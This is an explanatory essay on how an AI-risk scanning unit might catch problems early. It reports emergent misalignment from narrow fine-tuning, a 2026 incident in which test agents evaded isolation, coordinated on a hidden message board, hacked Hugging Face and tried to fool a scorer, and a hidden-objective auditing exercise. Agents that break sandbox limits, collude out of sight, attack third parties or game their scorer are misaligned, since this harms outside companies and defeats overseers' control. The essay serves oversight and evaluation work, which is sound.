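In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow harmful task could make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the model's answers were then misaligned. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

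The researchers found this by accident. They had been studying whether models can describe habits acquired in training, and they investigated further after a model trained on the flawed code rated its own agreement with human values strikingly low. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

Other groups soon confirmed the result. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in very small models. OpenAI's researchers reproduced it in their own models and largely reversed it with a little training on good data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe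 the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict its score on that question afterwards. If that holds up, developers could guess which questions are most likely to draw misaligned answers.

An earlier hint came in 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chatbot on as few as ten harmful examples could remove its refusals. It was natural to treat this as a way of removing safeguards, since that was a known worry. A model that helps with any request is also hard to tell from one that has become hostile unless someone asks it an innocent question.

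There is little reason to think a standing unit would have asked that question sooner. AI companies fine-tune models all the time and had far more chances to notice than Betley's group did. Before publishing, the group showed other researchers a list of real and made-up results and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real ones very surprising, so a panel that scored ideas for plausibility might well have rejected this one. A unit could have helped most by having somebody free to drop the planned experiment for a month. Betley's group could do this because it was small and had no release to test. A company could get the same benefit by funding a few such groups.

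### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models with part of their safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools, and were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. But they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

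The dates in OpenAI's technical report, and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show how many chances the company had to stop this:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes, which grew into an improvised message board.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
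- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Responders investigated an outage that the agents had caused. The leaders in charge did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, and testing resumed two days later.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
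- **20 July:** OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack.

OpenAI made the link about eight weeks after staff first saw the board. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Events during training and OpenAI's handling of the incident were outside their scope, so the account of who saw what in May and June comes from OpenAI alone, though much of it is believable because it embarrasses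 the company.

Some researchers had warned about groups of agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) listed collusion among the ways such groups could fail, and "emergent agency" among the factors behind the failures. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Bisconti and colleagues, who noted that agents can start to coordinate even when each one complies with its own rules. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) concludes that "None of this was unanticipated." Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues. That report names three kinds of failure and seven risk factors, so almost any accident involving several agents would fit at least one.

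A unit that took the warning seriously could still have searched the training logs for messages between agents that were supposed to have no contact, and from mid-May it would have found some. It would have needed to read the messages, not just count them. OpenAI later found that during one training run the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

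The unit would most realistically have helped by keeping reports of separate incidents in one place. If the team in late May and the responders in June had each sent it a short note, one person would have had both two weeks before the attack. The responders treated the June alarm as a question about one test, and the July outage as a security fault to repair. A person with both notes might have asked why agents in separate tests kept finding each other.

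Better emergency procedures would have been a more direct remedy. OpenAI now plans to page staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The attack came three days after the agents rebuilt their board on 8 July, so a unit that met once a week could have missed both events.

### Why four cases can't give a hit rate

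Warning signs are easy to find once people know what happened. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring for the types of behaviour in the attack "using the hindsight of our investigation". Nobody had that hindsight in May, and a unit with one odd note in its files would not have foreseen an attack involving 700 agents. Even after OpenAI disclosed the attack, an expert could misjudge it badly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) lists five mistaken beliefs she held when she joined METR's investigation. For instance, she assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers to their tasks.

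The four cases also leave out warnings that did not come true. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI-made fakes to swing results, but researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that the fakes measurably changed the outcomes of the elections they studied. OpenAI's 2023 contest for new risks produced scenarios in which AI helped someone start a financial crisis or bring down aircraft, and neither is known to have happened. These examples are a poor substitute for a full list of false alarms, because some of the dangers may still arrive, precautions may have prevented others, and most false alarms inside companies never became public. Incident databases don't help much because they record harms that occurred.

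Without a list of all the warnings a unit would have issued, nobody can work out how often it would have been right. A unit that flagged all four surprises would have been right half the time if it issued eight warnings, but only 1 per cent of the time if it issued 400. In the second case, managers would have stopped reading long before the fourth correct warning.

The unit's success also depends on how much it can examine. Suppose a company's staff notice 2,000 odd things a year, four of which turn out to matter, and the unit has time to examine 100. If it picked at random, it would catch 0.2 of the four on average. To catch three, it would have to choose 15 times better than chance. Perhaps good people can do this, but no published record shows it. The conservation scan doesn't show whether they can, because nobody followed up the issues it rejected.

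In the GPT-4o case, a little more information would have helped. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year. If it had recorded every tester's doubts about each one, it could tell whether "felt slightly off" usually meant trouble or whether testers felt that way about every update.

### What a unit could record in advance

The best way to guard against hindsight is to record judgments before the outcome is known. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones. A scanning unit could keep a similar log of everything it considered, including what it rejected, and derive four measures from it.

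For each lead, the unit writes down a prediction with an event, a deadline and a probability. In March 2025 a unit that had read the emails to Altman might have written, "There is a 40 per cent chance that by 30 September a medical journal will describe at least three patients with delusions linked to a chatbot." An outside reviewer keeps the predictions and later judges whether each came true. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

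If two of ten leads come true, a unit that gave all ten a 20 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A unit that gave the two real ones 60 per cent and the other eight 10 per cent gets 0.04, because it could tell them apart. The unit should also make predictions about the leads it closes, or its record will omit the risks it wrongly dismissed. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, but the unit can predict the smaller events it expects to see first.

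The time from first sign to decision should be measured from when anyone in the company first writes the problem down, which is earlier than drug regulators start counting. By this measure, the agents' message board took about eight weeks. The delusions took about seven months, if measured from the emails of March 2025 to the published measurement. Deciding to do nothing also counts as a decision, so a company can score well by dismissing problems quickly. In June, the on-call staff quickly decided to let the test continue, and they were wrong. The company should therefore also report how many closed leads it later had to reopen.

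One way to measure a unit is by the share of its flagged issues that others later adopt. If another team builds a test for a problem or an outside laboratory reproduces it, someone besides the unit thought it worth the effort. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania that the company added to its standing set. A unit could claim credit for such a test only if it raised the issue before the newspapers did, so its log needs to record when each issue first appeared elsewhere. A unit can also score well on this measure by choosing fashionable topics. Reviewers can correct for this by tracking a random sample of the leads the unit rejected and counting how many were adopted anyway.

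Someone outside the unit can test it blind by hiding a fault in a model, or adding invented complaints to the queue, to see whether the unit finds the problem. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it trained a model with a concealed objective and set four teams to investigate it. Three found the objective. The fourth did not, and it had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. This is a good argument for protecting a unit's access. The teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas a scanning unit should know only that tests happen from time to time.

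Emergent misalignment would be a good fault to plant, because a model with it can seem normal until someone asks the right kind of question. The tester should also send the unit some models without faults, since a unit that reports a fault in everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the unit finds seven of ten planted faults, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to over nine-tenths, so telling a good unit from a mediocre one would take several years of tests.

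If the cyber team designs all the planted faults, the unit will learn to find the kinds of fault that team thinks of. A psychiatrist or a fraud investigator should design some of them, and at least one a year should be a slow harm that shows up over months in complaints that each look trivial.
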